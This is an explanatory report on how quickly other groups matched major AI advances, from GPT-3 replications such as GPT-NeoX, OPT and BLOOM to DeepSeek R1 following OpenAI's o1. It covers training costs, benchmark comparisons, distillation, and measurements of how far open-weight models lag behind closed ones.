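Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of a ready dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks, with a 90% range of one to ten weeks. The lack of public training code added another two months (one to six). EleutherAI saved about a month (zero to three) by basing its settings on those in the GPT-3 paper.

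Black and colleagues had no published settings for a model of exactly their size, so they chose a learning rate between those of OpenAI's 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models. The text of their paper misprints it as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, but the full list of settings at the back gives the correct value, 0.97 × 10⁻⁴. Anyone who copied the number from the text would have been off by a factor of ten, the same size of error as in Minigo's first full run.

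### The small versions were within reach

OpenAI sold access to several sizes of GPT-3, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and DaVinci. It did not confirm their sizes, but outsiders inferred that Curie had 6.7 billion parameters and DaVinci was the full 175-billion-parameter model. Black and colleagues ran these models and their own on the same tests, with the same software and no worked examples. The averages in the last row cover the 16 language tasks where they report scores for all four models.

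| Test | GPT-J (6 billion) | Curie (about 6.7 billion) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | DaVinci (about 175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 51.8% | 50.5% | 53.5% | 59.2% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 40.9% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0% | 33.4% | 38.0% | 43.5% |
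| Two-digit addition | 23.8% | 2.5% | 57.0% | 76.9% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6% | 7.6% | 68.0% | 58.0% |
| Average of 16 language tasks | 45.0% | 46.8% | 48.1% | 51.9% |

GPT-J was slightly behind Curie on average, but most of the difference came from one test with only 104 questions. Without that test, the gap was about half a percentage point. GPT-J was far better at arithmetic, which Black and colleagues attribute to the amount of mathematics in the Pile.

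A volunteer group had emulated the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by June 2021, two months before AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1. By the usual formula for training compute, that version took only about 4% as much as the largest one. People outside the big companies evidently had enough skill to train this kind of model at a modest size.

GPT-NeoX-20B was better than Curie but well below DaVinci. Among the language tasks, the gap was widest in general knowledge, where DaVinci answered 41% of trivia questions correctly and GPT-NeoX 26%. In the spring of 2022, GPT-NeoX was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download, but Black and colleagues count it as only the thirteenth largest in existence, and almost all the larger ones were private.

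### Donated chips set the limit

EleutherAI had wanted to replicate GPT-3 at full size. It started with free access to Google's TPUs, through a programme that let Google test and advertise the chips. This was not enough for a model that large. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, then offered GPUs. According to Cottier, EleutherAI paid nothing for them, and CoreWeave got to test its new hardware and learn what customers would need to train large language models.

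CoreWeave contributed 96 A100s, the Nvidia GPU generation after the V100s used for GPT-3. The final run took 1,830 hours, or about 7,300 chip-days, and tests and evaluations took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the same machines. GPT-NeoX trained on about 470 billion tokens, so it used roughly 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, a little under a fifth of GPT-3's compute. At the same pace, training GPT-3 on those 96 chips would have taken about 14 months.

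Sid Black, the project's lead developer, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary talent and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought this was too optimistic, because a team that has never attempted a training run of that size has not yet faced the problems that come with it. He still thought there was a more than 20% chance that EleutherAI would have produced a comparable model by February 2022 if it had had enough compute from the start.

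The 20-billion-parameter run gives some support to both views. The team finished it and got a good model, but a programming error gave each layer two normalisation stets where the design called for one shared step, and the developers noticed too late to start again. Later tests on small models suggested that the error did no harm. If they had found a more damaging mistake at that stage, they could have lost most of the donated time.

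EleutherAI did not think releasing its model would help the leading laboratories much. Black and colleagues argue that those laboratories already had stronger models, and that the most important thing to know was that scaling up language models worked at all. As evidence that the details of implementation mattered less, they point to the number of groups that had built large models within two years. Most of those groups, however, could pay for their own compute.

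Donations also make the number of groups that trained a large model a less reliable guide to how many owned the necessary chips. EleutherAI trained a large model on CoreWeave's hardware, so counting it adds a group with the skill but adds little to the number of chip owners.

### OPT-175B: two months of breakdowns

Meta had its own money and engineers, and set out to match GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they largely followed OpenAI's published settings, including the same number and width of layers. They used less text in each training step and different training data, drawn from news, books, web pages, part of the Pile and a large collection of Reddit comments. They left out several parts of the Pile because these seemed to make training less stable in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

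The run used 992 A100s. The reference page *OPT-175B* dates it from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, although Susan Zhang, who led the planning, has said it lasted 56. At the speed Meta reported, the calculations should have taken about 33 days, so the page estimates that the job was making progress 52–59% of the time.

Much of the lost time went on hardware. Over two months, failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted it automatically more than 70 times. That makes nearly two interruptions a day. For a manual restart, the engineers:

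1. paused the run,
2. ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines,
3. took those machines out of service, and
4. resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

Meta took out more than 100 machines in this way. At the usual eight GPUs per machine, the run needed 124 machines at a time, so the replacements amounted to nearly a full second set.

The training was also unstable. Several times the loss (the model's prediction error) began to rise. The engineers' main remedy, which usually worked, was to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate. They had to choose the right copy, because the trouble had often begun before the loss rose.

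One warning sign was a scaling factor used in training. To save memory, Meta kept the parameters in a 16-bit format, which rounds very small values to zero. The program avoided this by multiplying the loss by the scaling factor, and reduced the factor whenever the resulting numbers became too large to store. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when training went wrong, the factor tended to drop sharply towards zero while the signals in the model's last layer rose sharply. They therefore restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals shrank.

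Early in the run they also reduced the maximum size of each adjustment to the parameters from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. An update to Megatron, Nvidia's free training software, made the run faster and more stable.

Decisions like these are an example of tacit knowledge. The GPT-3 paper lists a learning rate, but it does not explain what to do when the loss starts climbing. Zhang and colleagues note that developers generally leave such details out of their papers, probably because testing each change properly would require repeating an expensive run.

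Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the team's notes and its full logbook, a 114-page record by the engineers on call. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* use the logbook as their main example of training at scale. *ML Engineering* (2024) lists it with similar logs from BLOOM and GLM-130B and calls such records one of the best sources on unstable training. By 2022, a new team could read about many of the problems that earlier teams had to discover for themselves.

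Meta released versions of OPT with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for access to the full model, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the full model on these terms.

### Why OPT was so much cheaper

Rethink Priorities compares what the two projects cost:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
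| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (90% range $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The central estimates imply that OPT's final run cost one-seventh as much as GPT-3's. The ranges are wide, mostly because OpenAI disclosed so little, and GPT-3's run could have cost anywhere from 2 to 22 times as much as OPT's.

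New chips account for much of the difference. Rethink Priorities puts the A100 at up to six times as efficient as the V100, which would explain nearly all of it, but that figure seems to combine a faster chip with fuller use of its speed. OpenAI's V100s reportedly ran at 21% of their peak, or about 26 trillion operations a second, while Meta's A100s reached up to 147 trillion, about 5.6 times as many. The A100's peak speed is only 2.5 times the V100's. The remaining factor of about 2.2 came from running the chips closer to their peak, which depends on software and engineering as well as hardware.

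The comparison probably favors Meta slightly, since 147 trillion was Meta's best speed and may include calculations that the program repeated to save memory. But it suggests that a group repeating OpenAI's work in 2022 benefited from two years of improvements in public software as well as in chips. Cottier also thinks published methods and free software had made the job technically easier.

Meta's experience also shows that waiting can save money. A company building its own GPT-3 in 2020 would have needed tens of millions of dollars if its project went like OpenAI's, but two years later about $6 million was enough. Some of the 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and OPT may therefore reflect a sensible decision to wait, not only a lack of resources.

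### Whether OPT matched GPT-3

OPT's average accuracy only just met Cottier's 2% limit for a successful replication. He chose that limit partly by intuition and partly because Meta described OPT and GPT-3 as "comparable". This makes the test somewhat circular, since Meta's judgement helped set the standard its model had to meet.

The scores behind the average are also less reliable than they look. Zhang and colleagues used 16 tasks and copied GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper. Without worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks, did worse on two (the paper says three but names only two) and did better on one. On the other three, both OPT's and GPT-3's scores varied erratically with model size. One of those tasks has only 56 questions, so one answer changes the score by almost two points.

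For their overall averages, Zhang and colleagues dropped two tasks that seemed to favour one model or the other. One was MultiRC, a reading test, on which they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when testing GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's online interface. The difference must have come at least partly from how the two companies ran the test, or from changes OpenAI had made to the model. LAMBADA has the same problem on a smaller scale, since OpenAI reported 76% for GPT-3 and Black and colleagues measured 75.2% for DaVinci. When scores for what is supposedly the same model can differ by almost a point, a two-point limit cannot very reliably separate a match from a near miss.

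The result is even less clear when the input includes worked examples. The text of Meta's paper describes OPT's average performance as similar to GPT-3's, but a chart caption in the same paper says that OPT lags behind. OpenAI's main claim in its paper was that GPT-3 could learn from such examples, so a shortfall there would matter more than one elsewhere.

Outside these standard tasks, OPT was much better than DaVinci at recognising racist and sexist statements, scoring 0.81 against 0.67 on the version of the test that allowed three answers, but it was also more likely to produce toxic text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Reddit comments in its training data explain both results. They also found that OPT responded poorly to direct instructions, often got stuck repeating itself and made mistakes in simple multiplication.

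HELM, a large independent evaluation that Stanford University researchers published in late 2022, is more favourable to OPT. It tested the open models and OpenAI's under the same conditions, and ranked OPT slightly above the original GPT-3 in accuracy, with GLM-130B and BLOOM slightly below. On this evidence, OPT matched the GPT-3 of 2020 by the practical standard, whether or not it counts as a strict replication. But HELM ranked text-davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model trained further to follow instructions, far above all four. OpenAI was therefore already selling a much better model by the time Meta matched the original GPT-3.

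### BLOOM, GLM-130B and the first clearly better download

BLOOM was built by BigScience, a group of academic and independent researchers and staff from the company Hugging Face. The French research agencies CNRS and GENCI provided €3 million in support to train it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Unlike OpenAI and Meta, BigScience wanted a model that worked in many languages, which may partly explain why BLOOM did worse on tests mostly in English.

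Unusually, BigScience also let almost anyone contribute, and the most capable people gradually took over the important work. Cottier thinks this succeeded partly because the collective had already trained other models and could build on free software such as Megatron. This approach got BigScience around the shortage of specialists that held back other academic groups, but it still needed a government to pay for the compute.

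Anyone could download BLOOM, which made using a model of this size much easier than training one. Rethink Priorities estimates that running BLOOM on rented computers for a day would cost about $240 and produce 150 million English words. Buying the same amount of text from OpenAI would have cost about $4,000. A very good computer-science graduate who had taken a course on language models could set up BLOOM in about three months. By this estimate, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources to run such a model when about a dozen organisations or partnerships had trained one.

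GLM-130B followed a month later, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese startup Zhipu AI. It was smaller than GPT-3, but Cottier thought it was probably better. His report lists the model as available to anyone in one place and as requiring approval in another. HELM's ranking casts some doubt on his view that it was better than GPT-3, though HELM tested mainly English and GLM-130B was also trained on Chinese.

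As of 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after OpenAI's paper, Cottier was 90% confident that no model uncontroversially better than GPT-3 was available to download without asking permission. DeepMind, the first to train a better model, had needed seven months, so the public had to wait at least four times as long.

That wait arguably ended with LLaMA, a family of models that Meta announced in February 2023, 33 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta again asked researchers to apply for access, but about a week later somebody posted the parameters online, where anyone could get them. Even the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta had trained it on a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3, but because the model was much smaller, its final run took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

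## Reasoning models and the gap between open and closed models since 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model that anyone could download, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. After GPT-3, the public had waited 33 months for a downloadable model that was clearly better.

### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

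A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Older models could do this when a user asked them to think step by step, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it well using reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training by which AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported large gains in maths, science and programming. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for the best American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the problems. The new o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI did not release until December, solved 74%.

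OpenAI also published two graphs. One showed o1's AIME score rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other showed the score rising as the model used more compute to answer. Rivals therefore knew that the method worked and that more compute would improve the results. They did not learn the algorithm, the training questions, how OpenAI scored the answers or how large the model was.

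They could not study o1's reasoning either. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* criticized OpenAI for hiding the chain of thought while charging customers for its tokens. Customers saw only a summary written by a model. OpenAI said this was partly because it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it uncensored and therefore unsuitable for users. It also cited "competitive advantage".

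Rivals had some warning before o1 appeared in September. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, point to OpenAI's earlier research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and to its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. They write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on getting better answers by using more compute on each one. So some of the work behind the first rival models had probably begun before o1's release.

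Many groups then tried to copy o1. Synthesis AI describes one attempt, documented in three papers, that ended in simply training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic may have been the fastest follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that the company had a working version of the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so if the rumour is true, the release date overstates its lag by about five months.

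### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and released in December 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only part of the model for each token, in this case 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. It therefore takes less compute to train and run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token.

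Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks 32 questions whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, putting its reasoning before its final answer.
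3. Fixed rules give each answer a reward, *r*, for being correct and for using the required format.
4. The program compares each reward with the other 15 for the same question:

   advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

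Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some hard problems. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* argues that most of the difficulty was in getting a base model as good as V3.

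R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, although DeepSeek did not show it any examples of good reasoning. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over its work.

The algorithm, which DeepSeek had published earlier, is simpler than PPO, the usual choice. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer, much as AlphaGo's value network predicted the winner from an unfinished game. Such predictions are difficult when the model may later revise its reasoning. Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than the simpler algorithm with one setting at 0.95, the default in most public software, but nearly as well with it at 1. A team that used the default could have concluded that the whole approach was poor, much as a single misunderstood number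 held back Minigo.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek turned it into R1 in four stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, had people and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained V3's base model on them.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 worked answers, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the base model on all of them.
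4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The first of these stages reduced the AIME score to 59.0%, but the finished R1 reached 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero. The gains were much larger on tests of how well a model follows instructions and pleases its users, such as AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. R1-Zero already had most of the mathematical ability, and the later stages mainly made the model into a usable product.

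### What the two models cost to train

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13 times as much as GPT-3. It puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as R1, but calls this a speculative guess. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added little compute.

The estimate for R1 is firmer because DeepSeek published so much about V3. The usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 55 days, or roughly 110,000 chip-days. At $2 per GPU-hour, this final run would cost $5.3 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

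In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. Epoch had to guess how many answers the model wrote per step, and chose 65,536 based on DeepSeek's earlier work. The current version of DeepSeek's paper gives 512. With that number and the published 10,400 steps, Epoch's formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of its original estimate. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Epoch assumed an average answer of 4,000 tokens and R1-Zero's answers grew longer. The chips may also have run far below full speed while writing answers, so the cost was not necessarily a hundred times lower than Epoch estimated. But the new method clearly took very little compute compared with training the base model.

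A company that had already trained a good language model could therefore add reasoning at a small extra cost. It also needed problems with checkable answers, but not a huge number. DeepSeek lists 26,000 maths problems and 17,000 programming problems, many from contests and exams.

### Whether R1 matched o1

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
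| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming, share of human competitors beaten) | 11% | 62% | 89% | 96% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

OpenAI measured the first three models and DeepSeek measured R1, so small differences in score mean little. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek quoted scores for both R1 and o1, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish the comparisons that suit them. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, written the day after the release, called R1 the true replication of o1. By the strict definition, R1 was an emulation, because nobody outside OpenAI knew o1's design.

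Cloutier and colleagues, however, ran the models through their own benchmarks and found R1 12.1 points behind o1. By their measure, the gap closed only with an updated version of R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. Epoch AI's index of general ability is consistent with this, placing the May version within a point of the full o1 and five points above o1-preview.

| Starting point | Follower | Lag |
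|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 1.5 months |
| o1-preview, by the tests of Cloutier and colleagues | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 | 8.5 months |

The 1.5-month figure is a misleading measure of how fast DeepSeek worked, because OpenAI had already described the method and published o1's scores in September. A more reasonable estimate of the lag is four to nine months, depending on how strict the test is.

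Other companies followed at about the same time. Epoch's list of models includes reasoning models from Alibaba (a preview of QwQ-32B in November 2024), xAI and Anthropic (February 2025) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025). With DeepSeek, that makes five developers besides OpenAI in just over six months. However, the Alibaba preview has no score on the index and may not have matched o1-preview. By comparison, nobody publicly matched GPT-3 in its first six months.

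### Distillation and the small copies of R1

DeepSeek released R1's parameters. It also let users read the model's full chain of thought, as Second Thoughts noted in *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*. This gave other developers worked reasoning to train on, which OpenAI had withheld.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one token a 60% chance and another 30%, the student learns from both numbers. Most companies that sell access to a model provide only the finished text, so people now also use "distillation" for training on that text.

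DeepSeek demonstrated this with several small models. It trained Alibaba's downloadable Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at around 4 billion tokens in total. By the usual formula, one pass through this data with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/400 of the compute used to train GPT-3. Alibaba had already paid for the more expensive step of training the Qwen models.

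| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME than o1-preview had four months earlier, but 24 points lower on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. The smallest model beat GPT-4o on AIME but scored far below it on GPQA. Distillation evidently transferred the ability to work through maths problems much better than it transferred knowledge, so a small model that matches a large one on a maths exam has not matched it in general.

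### How laboratories with a tenth of the compute keep up

DeepSeek matched o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, and many of its competitors face a similar disadvantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways laboratories with little compute could stay close to the frontier (the best performance of any model yet released). It examines whether each would help them more than the leaders, because a method that makes everyone twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

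Labs behind the leaders could invent better methods of their own. DeepSeek did this with its reinforcement-learning algorithm and with a form of attention that needs less memory. A shortage of compute may even encourage researchers to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. But researchers need compute to test ideas, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google came up with the transformer and OpenAI with reasoning models, and both companies have plenty of compute. Epoch AI concludes that innovation probably favours the leaders, if anyone.

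Copying the leaders' ideas saves the work of finding them, as happened with reasoning models and with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the compute but scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Just knowing that something is possible can also persuade a laboratory to put more effort into it.

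Followers still have to work out the details and train a new model, which may take another three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they still have large research costs despite copying. The leaders can also copy the followers, most easily when the followers publish their models, as DeepSeek does.

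Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three. Ordinary training would take several times as much compute to match the GPQA scores of the Qwen models distilled from R1, and at least a hundred times as much to match their MATH scores, but these are only two tests. Wider sets of benchmarks suggest that distillation reduces compute by a factor of several. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Since the other methods also contributed, distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction there.

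Distillation would narrow a tenfold gap but probably not close it. A much smaller student model cannot learn everything its teacher can do, and a distilled model may do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks. Followers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to handle a wide range of tasks.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It says MiniMax alone collected at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long, which would make 100 billion tokens in total, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its small copies of R1. He thinks that much text could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training.

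DeepSeek had already responded to a similar suspicion about R1. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in 2025, the company's researchers said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training text, collected from the web, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but they deny deliberately including such text in the last phase of V3's training. These statements do not resolve Anthropic's later accusation, which concerns Claude.

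Outsiders have looked for evidence in the models' writing by counting the words and phrases each model uses unusually often, then grouping models with similar patterns. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. But people have used the same kind of argument to suggest that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such arguments.

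Whoever is right about particular companies, a developer's rivals can train their own models on the answers of any model the public can use. OpenAI's competitors could not train on GPT-3's answers until OpenAI sold access to it, and today they can train on far better answers. A developer can limit this by hiding the chain of thought, as OpenAI did, or by reserving its best model for selected customers. Hiding the reasoning makes sense because, as DeepSeek's third training stage showed, a few hundred thousand worked answers can turn an ordinary base model into a good reasoner. R1's release made that precaution less useful, at least for reasoning at R1's level.

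### How far behind open models are now

Several groups now regularly measure how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. These measurements do not compare closed developers with each other, so they do not show, for example, how quickly Google or Anthropic catches up with OpenAI.

In October 2025 Epoch AI calculated how much later open models reached the same levels as closed models on its general index, using levels that both had reached since January 2023. Open models were 3.5 months behind on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which Epoch summarised as about three months. The gap varied a lot, and just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Meta's open Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model.

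In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated the gap differently. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average. To test significance, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and it counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

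The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well open models can hack because anyone can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

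Epoch AI built a separate index for hacking from about fifteen benchmarks, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains. As of 16 October 2026, the best open model on this index, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months before, according to Epoch's list *Open-weight models*. A Lyptus Research study using 291 hacking tasks found a similar gap of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

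The most recent measurement is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's parameters became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

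The longest gaps come from *How far behind are open models*, a study by the team that runs WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. The team set score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. In spring 2026 the gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

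| Measurement | Date | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
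| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of the gap differ partly because the tests measure different abilities, and a single figure hides this variation. Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, and they were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs.

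Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks. They may train on tasks that closely resemble the test, or fail to remove the test questions from their training text. The WeirdML team suspects that open developers do this more, which would explain why their models do worse on private tests. Epoch AI also warns that its index may understate the gap for this reason. The WeirdML team thinks the gap on real work is probably even larger, because the big closed companies have more business customers to learn from.

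Private benchmarks may make the gap look larger than it is, though, so 8 to 10 months may be too high. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to part of one private maths benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores.

The measured gap also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose closed models first pass 50% on a test in January and 55% in March, and the first open model to reach either level scores 56% in September. The WeirdML team would record gaps of eight and six months, an average of seven. Raschka would look only for the first closed model to reach 56%. That could not have happened before March, so his gap would be at most six months.

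Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ because they measure the gap on different dates, and the gap grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. If the next one came 90 days after Kimi, the average gap over that period would be 109 days, which is the 64-day gap at release plus half of the 90 days. A measurement on release day gives the smallest gap, whereas Epoch's average for early 2026 includes the weeks between releases.

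It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. The WeirdML team finds that it was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since, while AISI finds that it narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four, but that increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the first figure, and Epoch calculated the two figures differently. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast with each new generation, but they base this on only three generations, and their own figures fit the claim loosely. Open developers took 8.5 months to match reasoning models, then 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The safest reading is that the gap has stayed at several months since 2024, which limits how long a leader can expect to keep a new ability to itself.

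All of these measurements depend on release dates, and closed laboratories often have better models than the ones they sell. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. If a closed developer waits four months before releasing a model and an open one waits one month, an open model released four months after a closed one was finished seven months after it.

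## What the lags show about how widely resources were shared

At least one rival matched each of the five advances in this table within about 14 months, but the number of rivals that did so varied much more.

| Advance and starting date | First-follower lag | Groups level after 12 months | Groups level after 24 months | Kinds of follower | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | At most 7 months in practical use, about 12 on ImageNet | About 8 (counted at 13½ months) | At least 15 | Universities, startups, large companies, a lone consultant | Practice with the method |
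| AlphaGo (version that beat Fan Hui), January 2016 | 10–14 months | 1 at most | About 3 | Two internet companies, a university | Skill in combining networks with search |
| AlphaGo Zero (three-day version), October 2017 | About 6½ months | 1 or 2 | About 4 | Large companies, volunteers, a team with Google's chips | Chips for self-play |
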